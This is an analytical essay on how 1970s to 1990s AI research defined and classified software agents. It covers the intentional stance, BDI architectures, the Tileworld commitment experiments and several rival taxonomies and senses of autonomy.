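Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope of predicting the machine's moves was to treat it as rational. Such predictions failed when a weakness in the program made it play a bad move, but they succeeded often enough to be useful.

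An intentional system, in Dennett's sense, is anything whose behaviour one can predict, at least sometimes, from the intentional stance. Dennett does not claim that a chess computer really has beliefs, and calling them "belief-analogues" would lead to the same predictions. A thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it, and the same person can use the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it.

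Dennett later distinguished orders of intentional system. A first-order system has beliefs and desires, but none about beliefs and desires. A second-order system also has beliefs and desires about its own or others' beliefs and desires. In Shoham's example from computer networks, processor B knows that processor A does not yet know the network is working again, so B holds back its next message. Described this way, B is a second-order system. These orders distinguish grades within strong agency, and there is no highest order.

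In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues for applying mental terms to machines and distinguishes when this is legitimate from when it is useful. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure, predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. McCarthy was willing to ascribe beliefs to thermostats. Because they are so simple, it is easy to see what the ascription means, but we also gain little from it.

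### The light switch

Shoham's best-known example is a light switch, which we can coherently describe as a very cooperative agent. It can transmit current whenever it likes, and does so exactly when it believes that we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits everything the switch does, but Shoham says it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical explanation.

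If anything can be described in terms of beliefs and desires, then fitting that description does not make a system an agent. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore define an agent more strictly, as a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance. The light switch fails this test because it has a simpler mechanical description. They add that the description needs at least one attitude about information, such as belief or knowledge, and at least one that guides action, such as desire or intention.

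One problem is that the result depends on who is describing the system. Wooldridge and Jennings observe that the more we know about a system, the less we need to explain it in terms of beliefs and desires. A child who has never seen the inside of a light switch might find it simplest to explain the switch as a cooperative agent. The chess computer might be an agent to its opponent but not to an engineer who could trace its program, and it could stop being an agent to anyone if someone published a short explanation of how it chose its moves.

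Wooldridge and Jennings reply that complete knowledge does not always give us a practical description. Someone with a full technical specification of a computer would still not use it to explain why a menu appears after a click on an icon. McCarthy had made this argument in more detail, by considering a program whose complete listing we possess. We could in principle find out everything it would do by simulating it, but there are still several reasons to ascribe beliefs to it:

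- We usually cannot observe the program's state at a given moment directly.
- A simulation of the program and its environment might be a billion times too slow.
- No finite number of simulations establishes a general statement about how the program behaves.
- The beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing.
- They are probably close to what the designer had in mind, so they help with debugging. One can often diagnose a fault as a false belief and then look only for the code that caused it.
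- The difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe.

This is a good reply to the claim that mental terms only cover up ignorance, but the test still depends on the observer, because someone with a faster computer or a different purpose might find another description simpler. Dennett accepted this dependence from the start, and Shoham went further, writing that agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer". This is a minor problem for a designer choosing how to think about a system, but a more serious one for anyone who wants to measure a system's degree of agency and have others get the same result.

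Shoham requires three things before a component can be called a "belief": a precise theory of belief that roughly matches ordinary usage, a demonstration that the component obeys the theory, and a demonstration that the theory is useful for designing or analysing the machine. Without such limits, a programmer could label one component "belief" and another "commitment" arbitrarily, and nothing would be lost by swapping the labels.

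Work on computer networks met all three conditions. Researchers there defined a processor as knowing a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the network in which the processor's local state is the same as it is now. Knowledge defined this way obeys a standard logic of knowledge, which researchers used to prove that communication protocols worked. Oddly, the logic implies that a processor knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is harmless when the deductions are easy, but it makes the logic useless for many cryptographic protocols, whose security depends on deductions that are too long for anyone to carry out.

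### Building beliefs, desires and intentions into a program

Strong agency can therefore concern either how people describe a system or how they build it, and a system can have one kind without the other. Shoham designed AGENT-0, a programming language in which programmers write directly in terms of beliefs, commitments and capabilities. A thermostat written in AGENT-0 would have mental terms in its program, but its simplest description would still be mechanical. Conversely, a chess program might have no component called a belief and still be easiest to predict by treating it as a player who wants to win.

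The most influential design of the built-in kind is the BDI agent, whose program represents beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. It comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, the process by which people decide what to do. A person's desires can conflict, and people never act on many of them. An intention is a desire that the person has committed to. Wooldridge's example is a graduate who intends to become an academic. The graduate looks for ways to do it and, after one university turns down a PhD application, tries another. The graduate also stops considering incompatible careers and can make other plans on the assumption that this one will succeed. But the graduate should drop the intention if success becomes impossible or the reason for it disappears, for example if the graduate expected an easy life and then learns that academics have to teach.

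Wooldridge gives the BDI program as a loop. In outline:

```
beliefs ← revise(beliefs, percept)
desires ← options(beliefs, intentions)
intentions ← filter(beliefs, desires, intentions)
return execute(intentions)
```

Suppose that Russell and Norvig's taxi worked like this and already intended to reach the airport. On each pass it would go through four steps:

1. Revise combines the latest percept with the existing beliefs. The taxi now believes that the motorway is clear.
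2. Options generates ways to carry out the current intentions, and perhaps new opportunities. Here it produces "take the motorway" and "take the back roads".
3. Filter decides which intentions to keep, drop or adopt. It keeps "reach the airport" and adopts "take the motorway".
4. Execute returns any intention that is already a basic action. There is none yet, so the taxi carries on.

On later passes, options generates more specific steps, such as "join at the next junction" and then "turn left now", which the taxi can execute. While the taxi intends to take the motorway, options should not produce anything inconsistent with that, such as taking the back roads. If a sign then shows that the motorway is closed, revise changes the beliefs, and filter drops the intention to take the motorway but keeps the intention to reach the airport. The taxi can then consider the back roads again on the next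 pass.

The filter function must satisfy one condition, filter(B, D, I) ⊆ I ∪ D, where B, D and I are the agent's current beliefs, desires and intentions. This means that every intention the function returns was already an intention or is a current desire.

On Russell and Norvig's ladder, this taxi would be a goal-based agent with an unusual use of memory. A goal-based program, as outlined, searches for a plan again after every percept. A BDI program also stores its decisions and uses them to limit what it considers next.

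The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model came out of a project at the Stanford Research Institute in the mid-1980s. The best-known BDI system, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System, saved time by choosing from a library of ready-made plans instead of building each plan from scratch, as STRIPS did. Engineers used it to diagnose faults in the space shuttle's reaction control system and to manage air traffic at Sydney airport. Anand Rao and Georgeff then developed a family of logics that specify how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions should relate to one another. Georgeff, Pell and colleagues later described BDI as possibly the best known and best studied model of agents that reason about what to do.

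### When should an agent change its mind?

Intentions also help with a conflict within weak agency between pursuing goals and reacting to events. Wooldridge points out that it is easy to build a program that does only one of these. An ordinary procedure pursues a goal and produces the result its author wanted if its assumptions hold when it starts, but it takes for granted that they will stay true until it finishes and that someone will still want the result. Combining the two is hard because each reaction interrupts the pursuit of a goal, and pursuing a goal without interruption means ignoring events for a while. Wooldridge compares the two extremes to managers who continue with a doomed project and managers who move from project to project without finishing any. In 1999, he still considered the problem essentially open.

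In a BDI agent, this becomes a question of how often to reconsider intentions. Reconsidering takes time that the agent could have spent acting, but an agent that never reconsiders will keep working towards goals that have become impossible or pointless.

Researchers could test this in Tileworld, a simulation designed for such experiments and described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990). A simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear while it works, at rates the experimenter sets. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning would depend largely on its environment.

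Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which never reconsider, with cautious agents, which reconsider constantly. The most important variable was how fast the world changed. In Wooldridge's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents tended to do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed new opportunities and intentions that could no longer succeed.

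A larger experiment did not find this crossover, which became the textbook lesson. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* aimed to replicate and extend Kinny and Georgeff's work in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel, build stockpiles and match the shapes of tiles to holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination, or 7,854 trials in total. Pollack measured effectiveness, the agent's normalised score.

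The most committed agent had a higher average than the least committed one throughout the range. The difference was not enormous, but it was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. It grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this pattern to two opposing effects. In a faster world, an agent has more distractions and less time to spare, so commitment helps more. But each missed opportunity also does more harm, because the agent can complete only a small share of its tasks anyway. At the fastest rate, both agents scored very poorly, which left little room for a difference.

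The results may be compatible, since the point of crossover should depend on how expensive it is to reconsider. In an invented example, an agent always has a hole to aim for that is ten moves away, and the hole has a probability q of vanishing during each move. A bold agent walks all ten moves regardless. A cautious agent checks after every move, at a cost of c moves, and heads for another hole as soon as the first has vanished. Either agent reaches a given hole with probability (1 − q)^10. The bold agent spends 10 moves' worth of time on each attempt, and the cautious agent spends an average of (1 + c)(1 − (1 − q)^10)/q. The number of holes each reaches in the time it takes to make 100 moves is then:

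| Chance of vanishing, per move | Bold | Cautious, c = 0.2 | Cautious, c = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| 10% | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The cautious agent is already ahead at 10% if checks are quick. If checks are slow, it pulls ahead only when the world changes so fast that both agents fail almost every time, and an experiment could easily miss the difference. Pollack's least committed agent had more kinds of task to weigh and stopped to think whenever it noticed a change, so it probably spent more time deliberating as the world changed faster. This may explain the discrepancy, but it is only a guess. Kinny and Georgeff also defined commitment somewhat differently, which could account for some of the discrepancy.

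A designer who does not know how fast the world will change can let the agent decide when to reconsider its intentions. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, add a test to the BDI loop. After each percept, the agent estimates what it would gain by reconsidering, minus what it would lose by taking the time, and compares the result with the value of taking the next step in its plan. In their Tileworld experiments, this agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy. However, it had a considerable advantage, because they assumed that it knew the statistical pattern of changes in its world and that this pattern stayed the same. Philosophers have since taken up the problem. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, looks for principles that determine when an agent ought to undo a commitment.

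### The 1998 restatement

In 1998, Jennings and colleagues defined an agent without mental terms, as a computer system that is situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Situated" means that the agent senses its environment and can change it directly. This excludes the expert system MYCIN, because a user had to type in its information and carry out its advice. "Autonomous" keeps its 1995 meaning. "Flexible" covers the other three properties of weak agency, though "reactive" is now called "responsive". Social ability no longer requires an agent-communication language, but it now includes helping others with their activities as well as completing one's own work.

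This definition excludes both the thermostat and xbiff, a small Unix program that shows an icon when new email arrives. A year later, Wooldridge counted both as agents in a textbook chapter, but reserved the term "intelligent agent" for systems with the three properties that make up flexibility.

Jennings and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the power of the approach comes from combining all the attributes in a single piece of software, though they allow that some attributes will matter more than others in a particular application. They state the claim as a belief and offer no experiment comparing an agent that has all the attributes with one that lacks an attribute.

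There is a good argument for requiring reactivity and proactiveness in the same system. Suppose a computer runs xbiff, which signals new email, alongside a separate program that plans its owner's day. One responds to events and the other pursues goals, but neither has to decide whether a new email is a good enough reason to abandon the plan. A single assistant with both properties has to decide this every time a message arrives, which is the problem the Tileworld experiments studied. The argument does not extend as easily to social ability, since Wooldridge's chapter explains the whole BDI design for environments that contain no other agents.

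## How did the taxonomies of the 1990s sort software agents?

Jennings and colleagues required an agent to have all the properties of weak agency. Several other researchers in the mid-1990s set a lower requirement and used the remaining properties to distinguish kinds of agents. Franklin and Graesser set one of the lowest requirements, which even a thermostat meets.

### Franklin and Graesser's definition

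Franklin and Graesser began by comparing ten existing definitions. Pattie Maes of MIT restricted agents to complex, changing environments. Three researchers at Apple required persistence, to distinguish agents from subroutines. Michael Coen, also at MIT, defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. His definition has almost nothing in common with the others. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that this was certainly true of their own.

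In ordinary English, an agent is either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission. Anyone who acts for another also acts, so "Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?" defines the wider sense. The paper compares things that clearly act, including people, most animals, Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert, programs that work inside operating systems, and simulated creatures, to find what they have in common. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time, following its own agenda and affecting what it will sense later.

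An agent's agenda can come from evolution or from a designer. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, traces it to built-in "drives". A thermostat has a single drive, to keep the temperature within a range, and its maker wired this into the mechanism. Whether something is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room.

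Here is how the definition applies to their own examples:

| System | Keeps running? | Output affects later input? | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll program | No | Not normally | No |
| Spell checker run on demand | No | Only if run again on the same text | Typically not |
| Spell checker that corrects as the user types | Yes | Yes | "Might well be" |

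The two spell checkers do the same job, so a program's task does not determine whether it is an agent. Franklin and Graesser exclude the on-demand checker for the same reasons as the payroll program. One reason, that the program's output does not affect what it senses later, fits the checker poorly because its corrections change the text it would read on its next run. The better reason is that it stops after each run and waits for someone to start it again.

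Franklin and Graesser also mention a payroll program that starts itself on a certain day of the month, to challenge an IBM definition that required only "some degree of independence or autonomy". The self-starting program is still not an agent by their own definition, because this month's cheques do not normally change next month's hours. Franklin later gave another reason for excluding payroll programs. He argued that the person who runs the program acts and the program is an instrument, like a carpenter's hammer, whereas a thermostat acts for itself.

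### Nine properties and a tree

Franklin and Graesser thought that the class of all agents was too large to be useful, so they collected nine properties from the rival definitions to divide it up:

| Property | Meaning | Required? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactive | Responds in good time to changes in the environment | Yes |
| Autonomous | Controls its own actions | Yes |
| Goal-oriented | Does not simply act in response to the environment | Yes |
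| Temporally continuous | Runs continuously | Yes |
| Communicative | Communicates with other agents, perhaps including people | No |
| Learning | Changes its behaviour on the basis of experience | No |
| Mobile | Can move itself from one machine to another | No |
| Flexible | Does not follow a script | No |
| Character | Has a believable personality and emotional state | No |

They write that every agent has the first four properties by definition, but their own example, a thermostat, does not quite fit. The table explains "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment, and a thermostat does simply act in response to its environment. It pursues an agenda only in the sense that it has a built-in drive, which is a weaker condition. Under a strict reading of the table, the thermostat is therefore not an agent.

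The optional properties sort agents into classes and subclasses. Mobile learning agents, for example, are a subclass of both mobile agents and learning agents. Franklin and Graesser compare this to mathematics, where one might define a broad class of spaces, add different conditions to get two smaller classes, and then study the spaces that belong to both.

They also started a tree modelled on the biological classification of living things:

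```
Autonomous agents
  Biological agents
  Robotic agents
  Computational agents
    Artificial life agents
    Software agents
      Task-specific agents
      Entertainment agents
      Computer viruses
```

Below this level, they could have continued classifying agents by control structure, environment, programming language or application. They tried control structure, splitting agents into planning and non-planning, then learning and non-learning, and so on. They noticed that this was another way of classifying by subsets of features.

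A tree works better for classifying animals than software agents. Animals inherit their traits together, so knowing that an animal is a mammal tells us a lot about its heart, its blood and how it feeds its young. Programmers can combine agents' traits freely, for example by adding learning to either a mobile agent or a stationary one. The order of the questions in the tree therefore makes no difference, and the answer to one tells us little about the others.

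These schemes also need a rule for what counts as one agent. Franklin and Graesser describe Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system. It has four layers, which wander through the directories, compress files, back them up, and put Sumpy to sleep when the system is busy. Each layer does its own sensing and acting and has its own agenda, so Sumpy is both a single agent and a group of four. The compressing layer can suppress the wandering layer, but Franklin and Graesser still regard the wandering layer as autonomous, just as a person in a lift is autonomous despite having less freedom of movement.

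### Brustoloni's three classes

Franklin and Graesser also describe an earlier taxonomy, from a 1991 technical report by Jose Brustoloni at Carnegie Mellon University. It has three main classes:

- Regulation agents react to each input as it arrives and always know what to do. They neither plan nor learn.
- Planning agents work out what to do. They may search for a solution as a classical planner does, adapt a solution from a similar past case, use methods from operations research, or use randomising algorithms.
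- Adaptive agents plan in one of these four ways and also learn.

This makes nine classes: one kind of regulation agent, four kinds of planning agent and four kinds of adaptive agent. The three main classes are ranked, with learning above planning. Like the recent accounts that rank learning agents highest among Russell and Norvig's types, this ranking has no class for a system that learns without planning.

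Brustoloni also defined autonomous agents as acting purposefully "in the real world", which Franklin and Graesser take to exclude all software. They still call Brustoloni's scheme a taxonomy of software agents and suggest using it to subdivide them. The three classes apply well to programs, so it is best to treat the definition and the taxonomy separately.

### Nwana's seven types

Nwana, who worked at the research laboratories of the telecommunications company BT, was surveying a field and wanted categories that matched what people were building. The typology starts from five ways of dividing agents:

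- by mobility, into static agents and agents that move around a network
- by how they choose actions, into deliberative and reactive agents
- by which of three primary attributes they emphasise: autonomy, learning and cooperation
- by role, if the role is a major one, such as managing information from the web
- by whether they are hybrids, which combine two or more approaches in one agent

Nwana drew autonomy, learning and cooperation as three overlapping circles. Autonomy here means operating without human guidance, and includes taking the initiative. The overlaps produce four types:

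| Emphasis on | Type |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy and cooperation | Collaborative agent |
| Autonomy and learning | Interface agent |
| Cooperation and learning | Collaborative learning agent |
| All three | Smart agent |

Anything outside the overlaps is not an agent. Most expert systems, for example, are largely autonomous but typically neither cooperate nor learn.

A system for hosting visitors at Carnegie Mellon illustrates what Nwana meant by collaborative agents. Some of its agents look up a visitor's interests and find suitable faculty members. The visitor-hosting agent then queries the faculty members' calendar agents to find out when they are free, books rooms and checks the schedule with a human organiser. Such systems are meant to perform better as a group than their best single agent, which Nwana writes as V(∑ agentᵢ) > max V(agentᵢ), where V can measure speed, reliability, accuracy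 or a combination of these.

Interface agents are more like personal assistants. In *A Panoramic Overview of the Different Agent Types*, the main part of the survey, Nwana follows Maes in listing four ways they can learn: by watching and imitating the user, from the user's feedback, from explicit instructions, and by asking other agents. Maes thought they would work where users' behaviour was both repetitive enough to learn from and different from user to user. If everyone did the task the same way, a programmer could build in the knowledge instead.

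Some people already doubted whether users needed software agents. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon had built a calendar assistant that learned several thousand rules over five user-years of experience, but they wrote that no one had yet shown that such knowledge could significantly reduce anyone's workload. Bob Balaban, a systems architect who worked on Lotus Notes, said "I know exactly what I want" and did not want an agent to guess.

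Nwana recognised that the five divisions could be combined to produce classes such as "mobile reactive collaborative agents". Agents, Nwana wrote, exist in a "truly multi-dimensional space", and there were also secondary attributes to consider, such as truthfulness, benevolence and emotion. For clarity, Nwana nevertheless collapsed this space into a single list of seven types:

- collaborative agents
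- interface agents
- mobile agents
- information agents
- reactive agents
- hybrid agents
- smart agents

Nwana left collaborative learning agents off his list because he knew of no agent that cooperated and learned without being autonomous. He included smart agents, which researchers hoped to build, even though he thought none existed yet.

Two reviewers of the survey objected to this list. One complained that it mixed agents defined by what they do (collaborative, interface and information agents) with agents defined by their underlying technology (mobile, reactive and hybrid agents), and preferred a two-dimensional classification. Nwana replied that only information agents are defined by what they do, while collaborative and interface agents are defined by what they are. Nwana added that reactive agents come from a distinct philosophy and are more than a technology for building the other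 types. An earlier, more hierarchical version of the list had also been less clear.

I think the reviewers were right about the logic, and Nwana's own account of mobile agents supports them.

A traveller could use an ordinary program to request details of more than 200 flights from several airlines' databases and sort through them at home. A mobile agent of about two kilobytes could instead travel to the databases, search them there and return with a schedule. Nwana calls the advantages "largely non-functional" because a static program could do the same job less efficiently. Mobility is therefore a matter of how an agent is built, and an agent of any other type can also be mobile. Nwana accepted part of the criticism and said the list deliberately sacrificed accuracy for clarity, which is a reasonable choice for a survey meant to guide readers through the literature.

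### IBM's three axes

A group at IBM kept the dimensions separate. Gilbert and colleagues proposed three axes in a white paper of 1995, and IBM's *Intelligent Agent Resource Manager*, a technical document from the following year, has a diagram with the steps on each:

| Step | Agency | Intelligence | Mobility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Asynchrony | Preferences | Static |
| 2 | User representation | Reasoning | Mobile scripts |
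| 3 | Data interactivity | Planning | Mobile objects |
| 4 | Application interactivity | Learning | |
| 5 | Service interactivity | | |
| 6 | Agent interactivity | | |

Agency is the agent's degree of autonomy and authority. An agent at the bottom of this scale only runs asynchronously, without making its user wait, while one at the top collaborates and negotiates with other agents, for example to schedule meetings or conduct auctions. Intelligence is the degree of reasoning and learned behaviour. On the mobility axis, a mobile script travels to another machine before it starts running, while a mobile object can stop halfway through a task, move, and resume where it left off.

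This is an early example of a graded profile. Choosing one step from each axis gives 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 possible profiles. IBM also drew a threshold of "intelligent agency", the minimum for software to count as an intelligent agent. Most agents in use at the time were static and did some reasoning, so the minimum evidently did not include mobility.

IBM's worked example is an agent for reading internet news. Every half-hour, a timer event triggers a rule that makes the agent refresh the newsgroups, and the news program reports each new item that arrives. If an item comes from a newsgroup on the Java programming language and its subject is "Java Security", another rule puts it in a special folder. This agent would be at "application interactivity", "reasoning" and "static".

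The steps are less orderly than they appear in the diagram. IBM put learning above planning, but its software allowed an agent to learn without planning. One component could apply rules to events while another watched the same events and modified the rules. Most steps on the agency axis concern what the agent can exchange information with, not how much it decides. A program that bids in auctions by a fixed formula would therefore reach the top step, while one that made difficult decisions using a single database might stay at the third. A program can also have authority without autonomy. For example, a backup program may have permission to read every file on a computer but no choice about what to do with them.

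### Did the products deserve the name?

Foner thought a true agent needed much more than Franklin and Graesser later required. It should take some actions without waiting for instructions, and learn how its user likes to do a task. It should also hold a "discourse" with the user, in which each side makes its intentions and abilities clear. If it misunderstands part of a task, it should degrade gracefully and still complete most of it, because people who delegate a task take a risk and need a reason to trust the agent.

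An automatic transmission is fairly autonomous, but Foner excludes it because drivers have no discourse with it. Even a human travel agent only partly qualifies if each booking is with a stranger who hasn't learned the customer's preferences.

Most commercial "agents" fell far short of this standard. Foner complains that most were barely autonomous "unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts", and that many failed too abruptly for anyone to trust them with more than trivial tasks. He also complains that sellers gave their software human features and then concluded that it must be an agent because it had them. Nwana quotes Foner's criticism with approval and calls the sellers' argument circular. Franklin and Graesser's scheme avoids this mistake because it treats "character" as an optional property that helps to classify agents but does not make a program an agent.

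Foner had the same fear of a backlash that Jennings and colleagues later reported, and warned of another round of "hype, crash, and burn".

Petrie (1996), in *Agent-based engineering, the Web, and intelligence*, doubted that even the careful definitions marked anything off. Petrie, an engineering researcher at Stanford, had three objections to defining agents as intelligent:

- Whether a program is "intelligent" or "autonomous" depends on the opinion of an observer.
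- Nobody sets out to build intelligence as such. People build a program to do a task, and others may call it intelligent if the task is hard or the program does it well.
- Plenty of other software is intelligent in whatever sense one chooses, so the label does not separate agents from the rest.

Petrie preferred Franklin and Graesser's approach because it did not rely on the word "intelligent". But their definition was not mathematically formal, and the condition about affecting future sensing was too open to interpretation. For example, if the payroll program stopped issuing cheques, employees would soon stop coming to work, and the program would read different hours the next month. Franklin and Graesser exclude such effects with the word "normally", but someone must then decide what is normal. Franklin replied to Petrie in private correspondence that he and Graesser had defined only autonomous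 agents, and that other kinds might exist.

Petrie also questioned Foner's favourite example, Julia, a program that explored text-based virtual worlds and answered players' questions. Julia mapped rooms in the background and spoke only when spoken to, except to deliver messages, which Petrie thought was not much initiative. Foner had already explained that Julia needed to map the maze in advance because exploring it after someone asked for directions would have taken too long.

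Instead of these definitions, Petrie proposed a test that an engineer could carry out. Agents must work on a shared task by exchanging messages in a common language, with message types that do not depend on the application. They must be able to start an exchange as well as respond to one. Petrie's example is a printer program that replies "sorry" because the computer holding a file is down. If it only gives one reply to each request, it is an ordinary server. If the other computer comes back the next day and the printer program sends an unprompted message asking whether the user still wants the file printed, it begins to look like an agent. By this test, the web's "search agents" of the time were servers.

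Petrie's criterion is more objective than judging a program's autonomy, because anyone with a log of the messages can check whether the program volunteered one. It is also much narrower. Herbert would fail because it collected cans without exchanging messages, though Petrie conceded that some databases might pass because they notify subscribers of changes. Petrie also treated the criterion as a matter of degree, so a program is more of an agent the more it collaborates through volunteered messages.

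### One mail assistant in four schemes

A program that sorts email could have three versions. The basic version applies rules its owner has written, such as "put messages from the bank in the Finance folder". The learning version remembers what its owner did with past messages and treats each new message in the same way as the most similar ones. The networked version also asks colleagues' assistants for advice about unfamiliar senders. None of them plans ahead or moves between machines.

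| Version | Franklin and Graesser | Nwana | Brustoloni | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Borderline | Not an agent | Regulation agent | Application interactivity, reasoning, static |
| Learning | Learning agent | Interface agent | No clear class | Application interactivity, learning, static |
| Networked | Communicative learning agent | Between interface and smart agent | No clear class | Agent interactivity, learning, static |

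The schemes disagree most about the basic version. IBM presented its own, very similar news reader as an ideal use of agent technology. By Nwana's criteria, the basic version is not an agent, because it neither learns nor cooperates. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, whether it is an agent depends on what it senses. If it sees only new messages as they arrive, filing one does not affect the next, so it fails for the same reason as the payroll program. If it repeatedly scans the whole inbox, moving a message changes what it finds on the next scan.

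The learning version passes their test more easily because its actions can affect what it senses next. When it puts a message in the wrong folder, its owner moves the message back, and the assistant learns from the correction.

The basic version fits Brustoloni's class of regulation agents, because it reacts to each message and always has a rule to follow, even if the rule is to leave the message alone. The learning version is neither a regulation agent, because it learns, nor an adaptive agent, because it does not plan. One could perhaps call it an adaptive case-based agent because it reuses past cases, but choosing a folder is hardly a plan. On IBM's intelligence axis, the same program goes straight from the second step to the fourth, so its score wrongly suggests that it can plan.

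In 1994, Lashkari and colleagues described email assistants that learned from their users and collaborated with one another. These assistants had all three of Nwana's primary attributes (learning, cooperation and autonomy), which would put them at the centre of Nwana's diagram of three overlapping circles, with the smart agents that did not yet exist. Nwana instead classed them as "static collaborative interface agents", because a smart agent has to learn, cooperate and act autonomously equally well. Membership of the type therefore depends on how much of each attribute an agent has. Three graded axes could show those amounts, whereas the overlapping circles show only whether an agent has each attribute.

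## What did "autonomous" mean in these schemes?

Most of the definitions and schemes from the 1990s require agents to be autonomous, or at least list autonomy as a property. The word had at least three senses: freedom from intervention, reliance on one's own experience, and the ability to generate one's own goals. The same machines rank differently depending on which sense is used.

### Freedom from intervention

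In Wooldridge and Jennings's definition of weak agency, autonomy is mainly freedom from direct intervention. This is close to the everyday meaning, and engineers used a similar idea when they defined autonomy levels for unmanned vehicles.

A system is autonomous by this standard to the extent that it works without intervention, regardless of how much its designer decided beforehand. A thermostat rates highly because it can run all winter without anyone touching it, and so does a factory robot that welds the same seam a thousand times a day.

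### Reliance on experience

Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience, rather than what its designer decided beforehand, determines its behaviour. They acknowledge in a footnote that people also call a vehicle autonomous when no human is directly controlling it, but say they mean something stronger.

Russell and Norvig illustrate the difference with a clock that shows the wrong time after its owner flies to Australia. If the manufacturer somehow knew the date of the trip, it could build in a mechanism to adjust the hands automatically by six hours at the right moment. The clock would then be right in Australia, but Russell and Norvig would credit the designer with the intelligence. The clock would still have no autonomy, because it would have moved its hands even if the owner had cancelled the trip.

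Russell and Norvig also describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. The beetle is free from intervention, but evolution has built in the assumption that the ball will still be there, and the beetle fails when that assumption is false. Their practical argument for autonomy is that an agent that relies on built-in assumptions succeeds only while they hold.

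Russell and Norvig don't ask for complete autonomy from the start, because an agent with no experience and no built-in knowledge could only act at random. They suggest giving artificial agents some built-in knowledge, just as animals have enough reflexes to survive until they have learned something.

It is less clear what it means for experience to "determine" behaviour. Russell and Norvig first write that an agent lacks autonomy if it can ignore its percepts. The table-driven agent uses every percept it has ever received, yet they say it has no autonomy because its designer worked out every entry in advance. They allow that a learning mechanism would give it some. Autonomy therefore requires experience to change how the agent responds to its percepts. On this reading, an ordinary thermostat has no autonomy either.

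### Objects, agents and autonomous agents

The third sense comes from Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*. They wrote their definitions in Z, a language for specifying software that is based on set theory. An attribute is a perceivable feature of the world, such as being blue, and an action is an event that changes the state of the environment. From these they build a ladder with three rungs:

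- An object has a set of attributes and a set of actions it is capable of.
- An agent is an object together with one or more goals, where a goal is a state of affairs to be achieved in the environment.
- An autonomous agent is an agent together with one or more motivations, which are desires or preferences that can lead it to generate and adopt goals.

A later paper by Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, has a simpler notation. Anything at all is an entity, with four sets that may be empty: attributes, capabilities, goals and motivations. Then:

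```
object           = entity with capabilities ≠ { }
agent            = object with goals ≠ { }
autonomous agent = agent with motivations ≠ { }
```

Every autonomous agent is therefore an agent, and every agent is an object.

A robot can be at any of the three levels. Without a power supply, it is an object that can only support things or weigh them down. With power but no goal, it could only move at random, so it is still an object. It becomes an agent when it has a goal, such as riveting a panel onto a hull, even if the goal is only implicit in its design. If it can also generate goals from motivations, it is an autonomous agent.

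The middle rung includes some surprising things because Luck and d'Inverno took "agent" to mean "one who acts for another". They point out that Wooldridge and Jennings had quoted a dictionary definition of "agent" as someone or something that produces an effect, but had omitted this second sense. Franklin and Graesser used the wider sense of acting.

In Luck and d'Inverno's scheme, a coffee cup sitting unused on a table is an object. If someone fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee. It is also an agent if someone turns it upside down on a stack of papers as a paperweight. When nobody is using it, it becomes an object again. Luck and d'Inverno claim only that the cup satisfies a goal, not that it has one.

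### Why the hierarchy needs motivations

If the cup is an agent only because it serves another agent's goal, that agent's goal must also come from somewhere. Suppose the cup holds coffee for a serving robot, which is carrying out an order from a café's computer, which is working for the owner. The cup, the robot and the computer each get their goals from another agent. If the owner did too, there would have to be a further agent to supply that goal, and so on without end.

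Luck and d'Inverno stop this regress with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. A motivation must be different from a goal, because if it were one, we could ask where it was borrowed from. Greed, their example, does not specify a state of affairs to bring about, but it could give someone a reason to adopt the goal of robbing a bank.

They also imagine a robot on a car production line with three motivations: achievement (fixing tyres onto cars), hunger (maintaining power levels) and self-preservation (avoiding breakdowns). The robot normally generates goals to attach tyres, but it may instead generate a goal to recharge if its power is low, or to pause if it is about to overheat.

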